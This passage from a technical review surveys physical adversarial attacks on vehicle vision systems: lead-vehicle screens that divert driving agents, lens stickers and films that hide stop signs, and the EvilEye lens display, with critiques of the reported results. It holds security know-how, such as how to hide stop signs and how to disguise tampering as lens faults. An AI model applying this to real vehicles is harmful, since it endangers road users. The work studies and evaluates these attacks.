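### Stop signs and what a passenger would notice

To keep the drive looking normal, the lead vehicle stops at red lights and stop signs and switches off the screen, so the victim can react as it normally would. None of the diverted cars ran a red light in seven tests, but two out of five failed to stop at a stop sign. Cars driving the same routes without an attack missed no stops.

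The two failures happened because a stop sign requires each car to stop at the line. The victim stopped behind the lead vehicle, then followed it through the intersection without stopping again at the line. Sun and colleagues compare this to the rolling stops that human drivers often make. But a car that doesn't stop at the line can hit crossing traffic, which weakens the claim that the attack poses no danger to the vehicle.

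The researchers also found that diverted cars drove about as smoothly as normal ones. They counted an average of 44 hard-braking events per diverted drive and 97 per normal drive. Nearly 100 separate hard stops on a short route is implausible, so these figures may count individual frames. Either way, the undisturbed agent seems to have braked roughly, so matching it is weak evidence that a passenger would notice nothing.

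Sun and colleagues did not ask any passengers, so it is unclear whether people would notice a wrong turn or a strange picture on the car ahead.

### Smoothing the image and changing the model

One defence against adversarial patches smooths areas with unusually abrupt changes in brightness or colour before the image reaches the model. Sun and colleagues added a version of this, called local gradient smoothing, to TCP. On the 14 routes with one intersection, successful diversions fell from 13 to 9. In the four runs where the attack now failed, the victim completed 98% to 99% of the attacker's route before drifting off it, so the researchers conclude that the defence had only a minor effect.

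This may not have been a fair test of the defence. The paper gives the width of the blur as 0.2. If this is in pixels, as is usual, each neighbouring pixel contributes less than a hundred-thousandth of the smoothed value, and the image hardly changes. That would explain why gradients (changes in brightness or colour between neighbouring pixels) were still 10.3 times as strong in the patch area as in its surroundings. Sun and colleagues attribute the strong gradients to their worst-case optimisation.

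The fall from 13 to 9 could also be partly chance. All four routes whose result changed went from success to failure. If the defence had no effect and each change was equally likely in either direction, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight.

To test whether the patches work across versions of TCP, the researchers built them against one version and used them on two others, over four routes. With one of these, the victim completed the diversion on all four routes. With the other, it completed the diversion on two routes and covered 89% and 79% of it on the remaining two. The versions differ in parts of their architecture but use the same type of image-processing network.

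That is a realistic test of what happens when a manufacturer updates software the attacker already knows, but it shows little about how the attack would perform on an unfamiliar system. The paper also cites the attack's success against both SimLingo and TCP as evidence of transfer, though the dedicated transfer test covers only versions of TCP.

### The physical test with small cars

In the physical test, the victim was a DonkeyCar, a small model car. It sent camera images over TCP to a server, which returned steering commands. A second small car drove ahead with a phone screen on its back. The researchers ran the test in two indoor settings with different floors, lighting and track layouts. The table shows the average steering angle for each patch, where negative values mean steering left. The car could steer up to 60 degrees to either side.

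| Patch on the phone screen | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.4° | +0.3° |
| Left | −20.5° | Not tested |
| Straight | −5.3° | +0.2° |
| Right | +13.1° | +10.0° |

The left and right patches had opposite effects in the first setting, so the victim car was not just reacting to a bright screen. The patches could therefore still influence its steering in a chosen direction after being shown on a real display and captured by a real camera.

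The real-world test covered much less than the simulation. The screen showed the patches in a preset order, so JackZebra's central feedback loop was not used to choose them. The victim's instruction was always to drive straight, so no patch had to overcome an instruction to turn at an intersection. Only the simulation tested whether victims would leave their routes and stop where the attacker chose, although the paper's abstract describes this as a result of both simulated and real-world tests.

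### Keeping the victim behind the screen

No full-size vehicle has followed a JackZebra screen. Wong and colleagues did not test a commercial driving system, and they write that, to their knowledge, no deployed vehicle uses any of the agents they attacked, including TCP. A commercial robotaxi may combine its camera with other sensors and detailed maps, which would give it more ways to detect that the road ahead doesn't match its route.

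Even against a vulnerable car, the attack works only while that car stays behind the lead vehicle. In simulation, the lead vehicle drove about 12 metres ahead and matched the victim's speed. On a real road, another car could pull in between them and block the victim's view of the screen, or the victim could change lanes or stop at a light that the lead vehicle had just passed. The attack worked in light, medium and heavy traffic on a single route, but traffic and red lights caused some of the failures across the full set of 39 routes.

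The attacker also has little control over when the lead vehicle loses the victim. On a straight road, this may only delay the diversion, since the lead vehicle can try to get back in front. If it happens as the two cars reach an intersection, the victim will probably take its planned turn, and the attacker will have to catch up and try again at another intersection.

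## Translucent stickers on the camera lens

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) introduced an attack on the camera itself in *Adversarial camera stickers*. They put a mostly transparent sticker with a few small printed dots over the lens so that a classifier would misread every object of a chosen type. Earlier physical attacks had altered the objects instead. A sticker on the lens moves with the victim's car and stays in the same place in every frame, whereas a screen on a lead vehicle stops working when another car pulls in between.

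### Why a dot on the lens becomes a soft blot

The light that reaches one pixel passes through the whole opening of the lens, in a cone that narrows to a point on the sensor. A dot on the front of the lens is much too close to be in focus. It blocks some of the light to each of many pixels, so it dims a patch of the scene without completely hiding any of it.

NASA Tech Briefs' *Model of Image Artifacts From Dust Particles* (2008) gives the calculation for specks of dust. Each pixel loses the share of its light equal to the share of the cone's cross-section that the speck covers. The dark spot takes the shape of the lens opening, which is usually round. For a round dot of diameter $d$ and a cone of diameter $D$ at the front of the lens, the share of light lost is

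$$\left(\frac{d}{D}\right)^2$$

A dot half as wide as the cone blocks 25% of the light, and one a quarter as wide blocks about 6%. Shrinking a dot makes the blot fainter but hardly changes its size. The formula also implies that a sticker suits only one kind of camera, because the same small dot would block four times the share of light on a lens with an opening half as wide.

Marks on a lens can also add light. Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009) showed in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders* that lens dirt both blocks light from the scene and scatters stray light towards the sensor. Li and Cao (2025) describe mud and dirt on window glass the same way in *Seeing through Unclear Glass*. Both effects change gradually across the image because lens dirt is so far out of focus, and the scene's fine detail partly survives. A sticker can therefore tint a region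 and reduce its contrast, but it can't produce the pixel-by-pixel pattern of a digital universal perturbation.

### The blending formula

Li and colleagues describe each dot by a colour and an opacity $\alpha$, which is highest at the centre of the blot and fades towards the edge. Each pixel becomes a mixture of the scene and the dot:

$$\text{new pixel}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{old pixel}+\alpha\times\text{dot colour}$$

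Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.3 and the dot is blue, with red, green and blue values of 30, 60 and 200 on a scale from 0 to 255. A pixel in the red area of a stop sign might have the values 200, 40 and 40. Its new red value is $0.7\times200+0.3\times30=149$. The same calculation gives 46 for green and 88 for blue, so the bright red becomes a dull crimson.

A white pixel in the sign's lettering changes from 240 in all three colours to 177 red, 186 green and 228 blue. The difference between the green values of the lettering and the background falls from 200 to 140, a 30% loss of contrast that matches the dot's opacity. The change also depends on the scene. The dot lowers the red value by 63 on the white pixel and by 51 on the red one, and it would not change a dark pixel's red value of 30.

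The formula simplifies the optics by giving the dot a fixed colour. According to Gu and colleagues, the light that dirt on a lens adds to an image depends on the total light reaching the lens from all directions. A sticker in direct sunlight could therefore produce brighter blots than the formula predicts.

### Measuring the dots before optimising them

An unrestricted optimiser would probably produce detail that the lens blurs and colours that the printer cannot reproduce. The possible changes depend on the ink, the transparent sheet and the camera, so they cannot be determined from the formula alone.

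Li and colleagues photographed printed dots and adjusted the formula until the simulated blots resembled the real ones. They then searched for a combination of dots that fooled the classifier, choosing each dot's position and colour from those they knew the camera could record. The formula is a simpler version of the display-to-camera mapping that later attacks used for projectors and screens. It needs only a few measured properties instead of a neural network, because a blurred dot has no detail to predict.

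The search used many pictures of one type of object because the sticker had to work on all of them. The attack was also targeted, meaning the sticker had to make the classifier give a particular wrong label.

### Turning keyboards into mice

The attack targeted ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of everyday things. The model gives each picture one label and is not part of a vehicle's driving system.

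In the digital tests, software blended simulated dots into ImageNet pictures. The main tests used six dots, but the paper's best-known figure, a targeted success rate of 49.6%, comes from a ten-dot version meant to make the classifier label keyboards as computer mice.

For the physical test, the researchers put printed stickers on a camera and recorded five videos of 1,000 frames each. On average, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label in about 52% of frames, the correct label in about 27%, and some other wrong label in about 21%.

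The 27% is hard to interpret because the paper gives no accuracy for the same videos without a sticker. ResNet-50 makes mistakes on ordinary video too, so the sticker may not have caused all the errors. The 5,000 frames are much weaker evidence than 5,000 separate photographs, since neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. The targeted result is more convincing, because a classifier with many possible labels is unlikely to choose the attacker's label in half the frames by accident.

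These results showed that a few printed dots on a real camera lens can control a classifier's output. Like the first tests of sign stickers, they did not show whether the method would fool a detector.

### Hiding one kind of object

Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, extended the lens-sticker attack to object detectors. They aimed to hide every stop sign while leaving cars, people and other objects detectable, so that the system would seem to work normally.

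Using a translucent sticker to hide a sign from an object detector is harder than fooling a classifier. A detector scores thousands of candidate boxes, and the attack has to suppress every one that would detect the sign. The sticker's blots also stay fixed in the camera's view, so the same pattern has to work for signs at many positions and sizes.

The patch had eight blurred ovals. The optimiser could change each oval's position, size, slant and colour, but the researchers fixed the maximum opacity at 40%. At the largest size allowed, eight ovals would cover only about a fifth of a widescreen image if they were round. A distant stop sign is much smaller than an oval of that size, so it will often be entirely inside or outside one. The patch probably works partly by tinting signs and partly by changing the surroundings that a detector also uses.

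The optimiser minimises the sum

$$\ell=w_1\ell_{\text{target}}+w_2\ell_{\text{IoU}}+w_3\ell_{\text{others}}+w_4\ell_{\text{print}}$$

- $\ell_{\text{target}}$ is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object, multiplied by its confidence that the object is a stop sign.
- $\ell_{\text{IoU}}$ is the IoU of the predicted box with the real sign. Reducing it pushes the box out of place.
- $\ell_{\text{others}}$ is the average change in the detector's confidence about the other kinds of object.
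- $\ell_{\text{print}}$ is a non-printability score, as in RP2.

The weights add up to 1. The researchers gave $\ell_{\text{target}}$ about three-quarters of the total and $\ell_{\text{others}}$ a tenth, so a patch that hid more stop signs could score better even if it harmed some other detections.

They optimised the patch on two collections of driving images and tested it on a third, so the test shows that the patch works on unfamiliar roads. Etim and Szefer's test of their "universal" sign stickers could not show this for the stickers.

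### What happened to the stop signs

In the physical test, a webcam with the printed patch on its lens filmed a computer screen showing driving videos. The researchers had designed the patch using the internals of YOLOv5, the detector in the test. For comparison, they tried eight randomly placed blots and two pieces of plain coloured film. The table shows the share of objects that the detector found without a patch but missed with one.

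| On the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised patch | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Random blots | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Plain red film | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan film | 98.9% | 81.6% |

The random blots hid about a fifth of all objects, whatever the type, so that much of the effect comes from simply putting something on the lens. Optimisation doubled the share of stop signs missed but hardly changed the share of other objects missed, so the patch was selective for stop signs.

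The sticker also made the system miss more than one in five of the other objects. These misses could cause a crash unrelated to stop signs, or make the system behave strangely enough for the driver to take over. Reducing them would probably require fewer or fainter blots, and even random blots caused nearly as many.

Zolfi and colleagues compare the 42.27% with a digital result of 42.47%, but the two figures measure different things. The digital figure is a fall in average precision, from 95.17% to 52.7%. Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how often its detections are correct. The near match therefore doesn't prove that printing and filming the patch barely weakened it.

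In most scenes, the detector did not find the stop sign until very late in the approach, so a tracker would have had nothing to follow before then.

If a detector normally finds a sign from 50 metres away and the patch hides it for the first 42% of the approach, the detector would find it at 29 metres. A car braking hard needs about 14 metres to stop from 30 mph and 38 metres from 50 mph, so it could still stop in time at 30 mph but not at 50 mph. Individual scenes would vary widely around the 42% average, and the experiment had no tracker or brakes to test whether a car would stop in time.

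Filming a screen also leaves out many of the conditions a car camera encounters on the road. A screen cannot reproduce the brightness of the sun, and the sticker was not exposed to changing outdoor light. Most cars' front cameras sit behind a windscreen, which adds dirt and reflections.

### Plain coloured film on a Tesla

Zolfi and colleagues separately tested a Tesla Model X with plain coloured film on its front camera. With red film, the car did not detect a stop sign. With cyan film, its display showed a red traffic light as green.

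The Tesla test used a film with no pattern, not the optimised patch, so the 42.27% does not measure how often the film fooled the car. The film required no knowledge of Tesla's software. The test is best understood as a demonstration that changing the colour of the incoming light can make a production car misread a signal. The paper presents it as a motivating example and does not report the number of trials, so the error could have been reliable or occasional.

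The paper does not explain why red became green. The lamp may have been bright enough to overexpose the middle of its image, making it look nearly white. Cyan film would then tint this white area blue-green and weaken the red glow around it. Red is the top lamp on a standard vertical traffic light, so the car seems to have relied more on the lamp's colour than on its position.

In the webcam test, plain film made YOLOv5 miss more than 80% of other objects, much as covering the camera would. The Tesla could still detect the traffic light through the cyan film. The webcam figures cannot be used to estimate how much else the Tesla missed, because the two tests used different cameras and detection software. The paper reports what the car displayed, but not whether it warned of a blocked camera or would have driven through the red light.

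### Who would notice the sticker?

Nobody normally watches the image from a self-driving car's front camera, so a visible blot may matter less there than on a phone or a security camera. Someone cleaning or repairing the car could still notice the sticker. Stronger blots also hide more of the other objects, which is a more immediate problem for the attacker.

Zolfi and colleagues measured this in digital tests by varying the maximum opacity of an eight-oval patch. The table gives the detector's average precision, so lower figures mean more detection errors.

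| Maximum opacity | Stop signs | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.9% | 98.3% |
| 30% | 70.1% | 88.3% |
| 50% | 51.8% | 81.9% |
| 70% | 38.6% | 78.8% |
| 90% | 36.6% | 70.5% |

At 10% opacity, the patch is hard to see but has almost no effect on stop sign detection. Raising the opacity from 70% to 90% hides few additional signs and reduces detection of other objects by another eight percentage points. Adding more ovals similarly reduces detection of other objects. With 15 ovals, average precision fell to 47.9% for stop signs and 72.5% for other objects.

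*Adversarial Camera Patch* (Tiliwalidi, Tian and colleagues, 2023) argues that the dots of Li and colleagues were too conspicuous in the image, and that Zolfi and colleagues sacrificed reliability to make theirs less visible. The table supports the second criticism.

The attacker must also reach the lens, which Zolfi and colleagues suggest could happen in the supply chain. Someone with that access could simply cover the camera, but a car may detect that fault, whereas a selective patch could leave the system running with no sign of one. The patch loses this advantage if too many other objects also disappear, so the 21.54% matters as much as the 42.27%.

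### What the attacker has to know

Both optimised stickers came from white-box attacks. Zolfi and colleagues tested whether the patch designed for YOLOv5 also worked against two other detectors by applying it to their input images. Average precision for stop signs fell from 81.5% to 57.4% on YOLOv2 and from 94.3% to 54.5% on Faster R-CNN.

These effects are large compared with those of many sign stickers, but they come only from digital tests, and the paper gives no results for random blots on these two detectors. In the physical test on YOLOv5, random blots caused about half as many missed stop signs as the optimised patch. Some of the apparent transfer could therefore come from ordinary obstruction, which would affect any detector.

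Tiliwalidi and colleagues attacked the detector without access to the model's internals, using a single translucent strip across the image. They adjusted the strip's position, width, colour and opacity with particle swarm optimisation, the method from the Tesla wiper test. The attack needs only the detector's label and confidence score for each attempt.

In digital tests on Chinese road signs, the thinnest and faintest strip caused an error in 40% of cases, and a strip of the same width at 30% opacity did so in 94%. Comparing these rates with the 42.27% for the Translucent Patch greatly favours the strip, because the program optimised a separate strip for each picture and stopped as soon as the detector made a mistake, whereas a sticker on a car's camera stays the same from frame to frame.

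The researchers then filmed printed signs indoors through real strips on a phone's lens. The attack succeeded in 78% of frames with two identical signs in view and 96% with two different ones. With the identical signs, the rate was 83% at 6.4 metres, 45% at 7 metres and 89% at 8.2 metres, which suggests that small changes in the view can greatly affect the attack's success. The paper also reports 88% success with real signs outdoors.

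The attack is black-box in the usual research sense, but it needs confidence scores that an outsider could not normally get from a production car. An attacker might instead optimise the strip on a similar detector and hope that it also works on the car's, but the method was meant to avoid that uncertainty.

### Later stickers and current cars

In *Adversarial Color Film* (2022), Hu and Shi optimised the physical properties of a coloured film and reported that its effects transfer well between models. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes translucent stickers printed with raindrop-like patterns. These could be less suspicious than coloured dots, since real raindrops are common on a car. EvilEye replaces the sticker with a small display, so the attacker can change the pattern as the scene changes.

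Sticker designs have advanced faster than the evidence on production cars. Tiliwalidi and colleagues used a phone camera and a publicly available detector. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), which uses scratches instead of printed patterns, still describes lens stickers as attacks on image classifiers and two-dimensional object detectors. The 2020 Tesla film test remains useful because it involved a real car's camera and software, but Tesla has since changed both. The test is therefore poor evidence of how a current car would react to coloured film. It is even weaker evidence for an optimised sticker, which an attacker would first have to design for that car's lens and for a detector they cannot inspect.

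## A small display mounted in front of the lens

A sticker on the lens has a fixed pattern, which has to work on every sign the attacker cares about and can't be switched off. *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes EvilEye, an attack that uses a small see-through display instead. EvilEye overlays coloured light on the camera's view of the real scene and changes the pattern to suit the sign ahead.

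### Choosing a pattern during the drive

The device combines the display with an auxiliary sensor that determines which sign is coming up. The sensor could be a second camera or a GPS receiver with a map of traffic signs. A person watching the vehicle could also take the sensor's place and control the display remotely.

The attacker prepares one universal perturbation in advance for each type of sign, so the device only has to look up the right one. Computing a new pattern for every scene would probably be too slow for small hardware. Each pattern consists of soft coloured dots, like those on the sticker of Li and colleagues. The optimiser is white-box and uses 1,000 pictures of each type of sign that vary in distance, angle and lighting.

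The display can go dark between signs, which makes the attack harder to notice. Han and colleagues also designed the patterns to resemble the colour errors of a poor lens, so that someone reviewing the footage after a crash might blame the camera. This deception would fail if the investigator found the device.

### Why added light behaves differently from a sticker

The prototype works like a head-up display. A half-silvered mirror in front of the lens reflects an ordinary small screen into the camera while letting the scene through. If $S$ is the light that would reach a pixel from the scene and $D$ the light from the screen, an even split gives

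$$\text{light at the pixel}=\tfrac12 S+\tfrac12 D$$

The screen adds a fixed amount of light to the image, so its effect fades as the scene gets brighter, as a projector's does. Dots as bright as the white lettering on a sign at 120 lux would add only 4% to the lettering's brightness at 3,000 lux. A dot on a sticker instead blocks a fixed share of the scene's light, so its effect grows in proportion to the scene's brightness.

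Added light can make a sign hard to read by reducing contrast, even though it can't darken anything. If the lettering sends 100 units of green light to the camera and the red background sends 10, the lettering is ten times brighter. Adding 50 units to both leaves it 2.5 times brighter.

*Screen Perturbation* (Ye, Lan and colleagues, 2023) measured the two effects separately on phones whose front camera sits behind the screen. Even when dark, such a screen blocks and scatters light. In simulated pictures, this lowered the accuracy of the classifier ResNet-50 from 94.2% to 74.4%, and a standard deblurring filter restored it to 94.6%. When the researchers lit a single, carefully chosen screen pixel, accuracy fell to 20.8%. Deblurring raised it only to 26.8%, because the filter can reverse a known blur but cannot separate the screen's light from the light of the scene.

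On real phones, the accuracy of one face-recognition model fell from 94.7% to 81.1% when the camera was behind a dark screen, and to 4.0% when one pixel was lit. The phone attack needs only an app that can draw on the screen, but a vehicle's camera has no screen in front of it, so an attacker has to add one.

*Light Lies* (2021), an earlier study, created a changeable attack without adding light by putting a programmable light modulator inside the camera's optical path. It describes the result as a convolution, meaning that the modulator changes how light from each point of the scene spreads across the image. The altered image brightens in proportion to the scene, so the effect should not fade in daylight as EvilEye's does. But the design needs extra lenses to relay the image to the sensor, which makes it much harder to add to a finished camera.

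### Learning how the camera records the display

As with other screens, the camera records the display's colours differently from how they appear in the image file. In this setup, the mirror may also distort the pattern, and the screen is too close to the lens to be in focus, so its dots blur.

Han and colleagues considered these effects too complicated to model one at a time, so they trained a neural network to predict the combined result. They showed 10,000 random dot patterns on the display and photographed each scene with the display on and off. Subtracting one photograph from the other left only the display's contribution:

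$$I_p = I_{\text{on}}-I_{\text{off}}$$

The network learned to predict $I_p$ from the original pattern. During optimisation, the program adds the predicted $I_p$ to pictures of signs. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* also uses a trained end-to-end model, but for light projected into a camera from a distance.

Lovisotto and colleagues used a simpler network to predict how projected colours would appear on a sign. EvilEye's mapping also has to predict shape and blur. Han and colleagues chose a U-Net, which processes an image at several scales, and compared it with two other networks with about the same number of weights. In predicting the recorded pattern, the simple type had 45 times the U-Net's squared error, and a plain convolutional network had seven times. Han and colleagues give no attack success rates for the weaker networks,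 so it is unclear how much accuracy the attack needs. In the robot-car test by Chahe and colleagues, the attack failed completely without such a mapping.

Adding $I_p$ to a finished picture is also an approximation. Light adds up exactly at the lens, but cameras brighten dark areas more than bright ones when they produce the final image. With a common tone curve, extra light equal to 10% of the sensor's maximum raises a dark pixel (at 10% of the maximum) by about 33 steps out of 255, but a bright pixel (at 70%) by only about 14. The paper's mapping networks also learned from patterns with at most 50 dots, while the attack patterns had 100. The attack's success suggests that neither problem was serious on this camera.

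### Tests with miniature signs

Han and colleagues attacked a Raspberry Pi camera, a cheap module for hobby computers. They made models of 17 types of traffic sign, each about 3 cm wide, and recorded videos of about 500 frames while moving the models in front of the lens. A real stop sign is about 76 cm wide, so the greatest test distance, 47 cm, corresponds to 12 metres on a road.

The experiments targeted one classifier and two object detectors. The classifier was a version of ResNet-50 trained on American signs, with 99% accuracy on ordinary pictures. The detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, were trained on a general image collection in which the only type of sign is the stop sign, so their results cover only stop signs. An attack counted as a success if the classifier gave any wrong label or the detector missed the sign. The results therefore don't show how often an attacker could get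 a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign, the example in the paper's overview.

The short distances in the tests favour the attack. A car at 30 mph needs just over 12 metres to stop. If its detector had found the sign at 20 metres, an attack that worked perfectly within 12 metres would probably come too late. The tests also had no tracker, no memory of earlier signs, and no system that braked in response to the camera.

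### Success from dim light to direct sun

Indoors, a floodlight raised the illuminance from 120 to 3,000 lux. The attack succeeded against the classifier in every frame up to 600 lux, in 92.7% of frames at 1,500 lux and in 88.7% at 3,000 lux.

Han and colleagues used the same equipment for outdoor tests on a road. The attack on the detectors was nearly perfect up to 600 lux and weaker in brighter light, though the researchers still describe it as effective at 3,000 lux. They suggest that detectors are harder to fool because only the dots in and around the sign affect its detection.

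In direct sunlight, the attack used a grey filter in front of the device. The filter blocked about 90% of the light from the scene but none of the light from the display. This reduced a 60,000 lux scene to the equivalent of 6,000 lux at the camera, and the attack succeeded in more than 80% of frames.

The filter makes the attack possible in sunshine, but together with the mirror it leaves the camera about 5% of its normal light, day and night. A car could brighten the picture electronically, but by dusk the image would probably be very noisy. The attacker would have to remove the filter or risk the car detecting a fault.

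Han and colleagues say that earlier attacks using light reached a success rate similar to EvilEye's only below 120 lux. This understates SLAP, the projector attack by Lovisotto and colleagues, which fooled YOLOv3 in nearly every frame at 300 lux indoors. EvilEye still has an advantage in bright light, because its screen is next to the lens and doesn't have to illuminate a distant sign.

These tests used a fixed exposure and colour balance. A vehicle camera adjusts both as the scene changes, and the display's bright dots could also trigger an adjustment. The mapping would have to predict the pattern under all the resulting settings.

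### Is changing the pattern worth it?

To measure the benefit of switching patterns, Han and colleagues compared EvilEye with a single pattern optimised for all 17 types of sign. They averaged each attack's success rate over 1,000 routes sampled from an online map, with about 100 signs on each. EvilEye's changing patterns had a clearly higher average, because each had to work on only one type of sign.

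This is better evidence that switching patterns helps than the experiment by Hoory and colleagues, who used screens to hide cars and had far fewer training images for each pattern. The fixed pattern also appeared on the same display, so the comparison measures the effect of changing the pattern, not the difference between a screen and a sticker.

The comparison assumes that the device always identifies the sign in view correctly. On a real route, the map could be out of date, two signs could share a pole, or the GPS position could be wrong by several metres. The paper reports no test of how quickly or reliably the auxiliary sensor would choose a pattern. An attacker who wants to hide only stop signs would gain little from switching patterns, but could still find it useful to turn the pattern off.

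### Uneven transfer between models

Patterns built against one detector often worked on the other, but they rarely fooled the classifier, ResNet-50. In nine of the ten combinations of source model and light level they never fooled it, and in the tenth they fooled it in only a few per cent of frames. The table shows the results for patterns built against ResNet-50 and tested on the detectors, and for transfer between the two detectors.

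| Light | ResNet-50 pattern on YOLOv3 | ResNet-50 pattern on Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 pattern on Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN pattern on YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 68% | 98% | 100% | 95% |
| 600 lux | 14% | 33% | 87% | 32% |
| 1,400 lux, with filter | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 5,000 lux, with filter | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40,000 lux, with filter | 27% | 45% | 63% | 82% |

Han and colleagues explain that the two detectors do the same task and were trained on the same images, while the classifier does a different task and was trained on other images. That accounts for the good transfer between detectors, but not for why the classifier's patterns fooled both detectors so often when the detectors' patterns almost never fooled the classifier. The detectors may miss small signs whenever coloured light covers them, whatever the pattern. A test with random dots would help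 settle this, since even random blots hid some stop signs in the sticker test by Zolfi and colleagues.

The filter results are also puzzling because the rates are much higher than those at 600 lux. They should be close, since the filter at 5,000 lux lets through about as much light as an unfiltered scene at 500 lux. Some other difference between the tests, such as the camera's exposure, must have helped the attack or made the signs harder to detect.

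Google Vision, a commercial image-recognition service, failed to name the stop sign in 100% of cases, whichever model the pattern came from and however bright the light. Han and colleagues conclude that it cannot defend against EvilEye, but they don't report how often it recognised the miniature signs with the display off. Lovisotto and colleagues found that Google's service missed most full-size stop signs beyond 6 metres even without an attack. Google Vision's failure rate may have stayed at 100%, while every other rate varied, partly because it would have missed some of the signs anyway.

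### Four defences on the classifier

The researchers tested four defences, all on ResNet-50.

SentiNet looks for a small region that controls the classifier's output and checks whether it also changes the output on other images. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels in the image to remove fine differences. Input randomisation slightly resizes the image and pads its edges by random amounts. Physical adversarial training trains the classifier on images that have misleading patches over part of the object.

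The table shows the share of frames in which the attack still succeeded. For feature squeezing, it gives the best setting at each light level.

| Light | No defence | SentiNet | Feature squeezing | Input randomisation | Physical adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100% | 100% | 94.1% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 180 lux | 100% | 100% | 59.2% | 98.3% | 100% |
| 300 lux | 100% | 100% | 84.1% | 90.5% | 100% |
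| 600 lux | 100% | 100% | 89.9% | 95.8% | 75.3% |
| 1,500 lux | 92.7% | 87.0% | 28.3% | 92.2% | 26.1% |
| 3,000 lux | 88.7% | 67.5% | 86.8% | 91.4% | 34.3% |

SentiNet probably failed because the pattern is spread over many dots, none of which fools the classifier on its own. Random resizing did little, as expected, because the broad, blurred dots don't depend on exact pixel positions. Feature squeezing worked only when it left very few colour levels, and even then its results were erratic. The attack's success rate was 28.3% at 1,500 lux and 86.8% at 3,000 lux, even though the display is fainter relative to the scene in the brighter light. Using feature squeezing in a car would also mean choosing a setting before it was clear which one would work.

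Physical adversarial training had no effect up to 300 lux but cut the attack's success to about a third or less at 1,500 lux and above. Han and colleagues suspect it would have helped more if the training patches had added light instead of covering the object. Such training has had mixed results in other studies. In tests by Lovisotto and colleagues, it almost completely protected one classifier against projected patterns. Ye and colleagues trained face-recognition models on pictures with one-pixel screen patterns, but the models still identified only about 10% or fewer of the attacked faces.

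The improvement at high illuminance may also disappear if the attacker uses the grey filter. At 3,000 lux, the filter would cut the light reaching the camera to the level of a 300-lux scene, where adversarial training did not help. Han and colleagues did not test the defences with the filter in place.

### Fitting the device to a car

An EvilEye pattern works only on the camera for which the attacker trained the mapping, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. They add that changing the camera's hardware or software could weaken the attack. The attacker would therefore need the same camera as the target car, access to that camera's images, and a copy of the driving system's recognition model or a close substitute.

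The device also has to stay on the vehicle. The prototype is slightly larger than an Apple Watch, and a car's front camera usually sits behind the windscreen, close to the glass. An attacker would have to fit the device inside the cabin or fasten it to the outside of the windscreen, where rain, wipers and the driver could interfere with it. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), which proposes an attack on the signs instead, rejects film-based camera attacks as unrealistic because they require direct access to the camera. Access is difficult, but a rental car or a vehicle in a workshop gives an attacker more opportunity than a car passing on the road. Han and colleagues name surveillance and authentication cameras as easier targets.

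The researchers chose a see-through display partly to avoid obstruction detection. They assumed that the car would switch off automatic steering if it detected a blocked camera, and that EvilEye would not trigger this safeguard, but they did not test this. Turning off the display removes the dots, but the mirror still blocks half the scene's light. Automatic exposure can compensate for that in daylight, so a simple brightness check might not detect the mirror, though checking for lost contrast, reflections or differences from the car's other cameras might.

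### Changeable displays and lens attacks since 2023

No one seems to have published a replication of EvilEye on a vehicle's own camera by October 2026. Later work has separately studied its two main ideas, a changeable pattern and tampering at the lens.

*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) also uses a changeable pattern, but puts the display on the traffic sign. The display uses near-infrared light, which people can't see but many cameras record, and draws its image by persistence of vision, with moving lights that flash in sequence. The attacker can trigger it remotely and doesn't need to touch the victim's car. But the attack works only at that sign, whereas EvilEye's display was put on the camera so that the attack would travel with the car.

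Other attacks also alter what reaches the camera at the lens, but without electronics. *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) places extra lenses on the camera to make objects appear nearer or farther away. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* uses a small scratch, partly because an unfamiliar sticker on the lens would reveal the attack to an inspector who found it. A display with a mirror and a power supply would look at least as suspicious.

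## Scratches and added optics on the lens cover

SLASH (Scratch-induced Lens Adversarial Streak Hijacking) uses small scratches on the lens or the clear cover in front of it to make a model misjudge the distance to another vehicle. Qinlin He and colleagues describe the attack in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, a paper for the 2027 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium. The scratches have almost no effect until a bright point of light, such as a headlight, shines through them.

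### How a model judges distance with one camera

A single image does not determine how far away anything is, since a small car nearby can look the same as a large one farther off. A depth model, which estimates a distance for every pixel, has to rely on patterns it learned in training. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, describe two cues that such a model can use:

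$$Z=\frac{fH}{h}\qquad\text{and}\qquad Z=\frac{fY}{y}$$

Here $Z$ is the distance and $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. The first cue compares an object's real height $H$ with its height $h$ in the image, so the model needs an estimate of how tall such objects usually are. The second uses the camera's height $Y$ above the road and the vertical distance $y$ in the image from the horizon down to the point where the object touches the ground. It works only if the road is flat.

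Both cues depend on finding edges accurately. Suppose a camera is 1.5 metres above the road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. In its image, the tyres of a car 20 metres away touch the road 75 pixels below the horizon. If a bright streak made the model place that point 15 pixels too high, the second formula would give a distance of 25 metres.

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* suggests that streaks interfere with several cues, including outlines, local contrast and the place where an object meets the ground. It does not measure which of these matters most.

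### How a scratch turns a headlight into a streak

A scratch scatters some of the light from each point in the scene, mostly in one direction, so that light forms a line on the sensor instead of a point. *Flare7K++* (2023), which covers removing such streaks from photographs, compares abrasions that run in one direction to a grating, a surface whose fine parallel lines spread light into beams. Only a very bright point produces a streak strong enough to notice.

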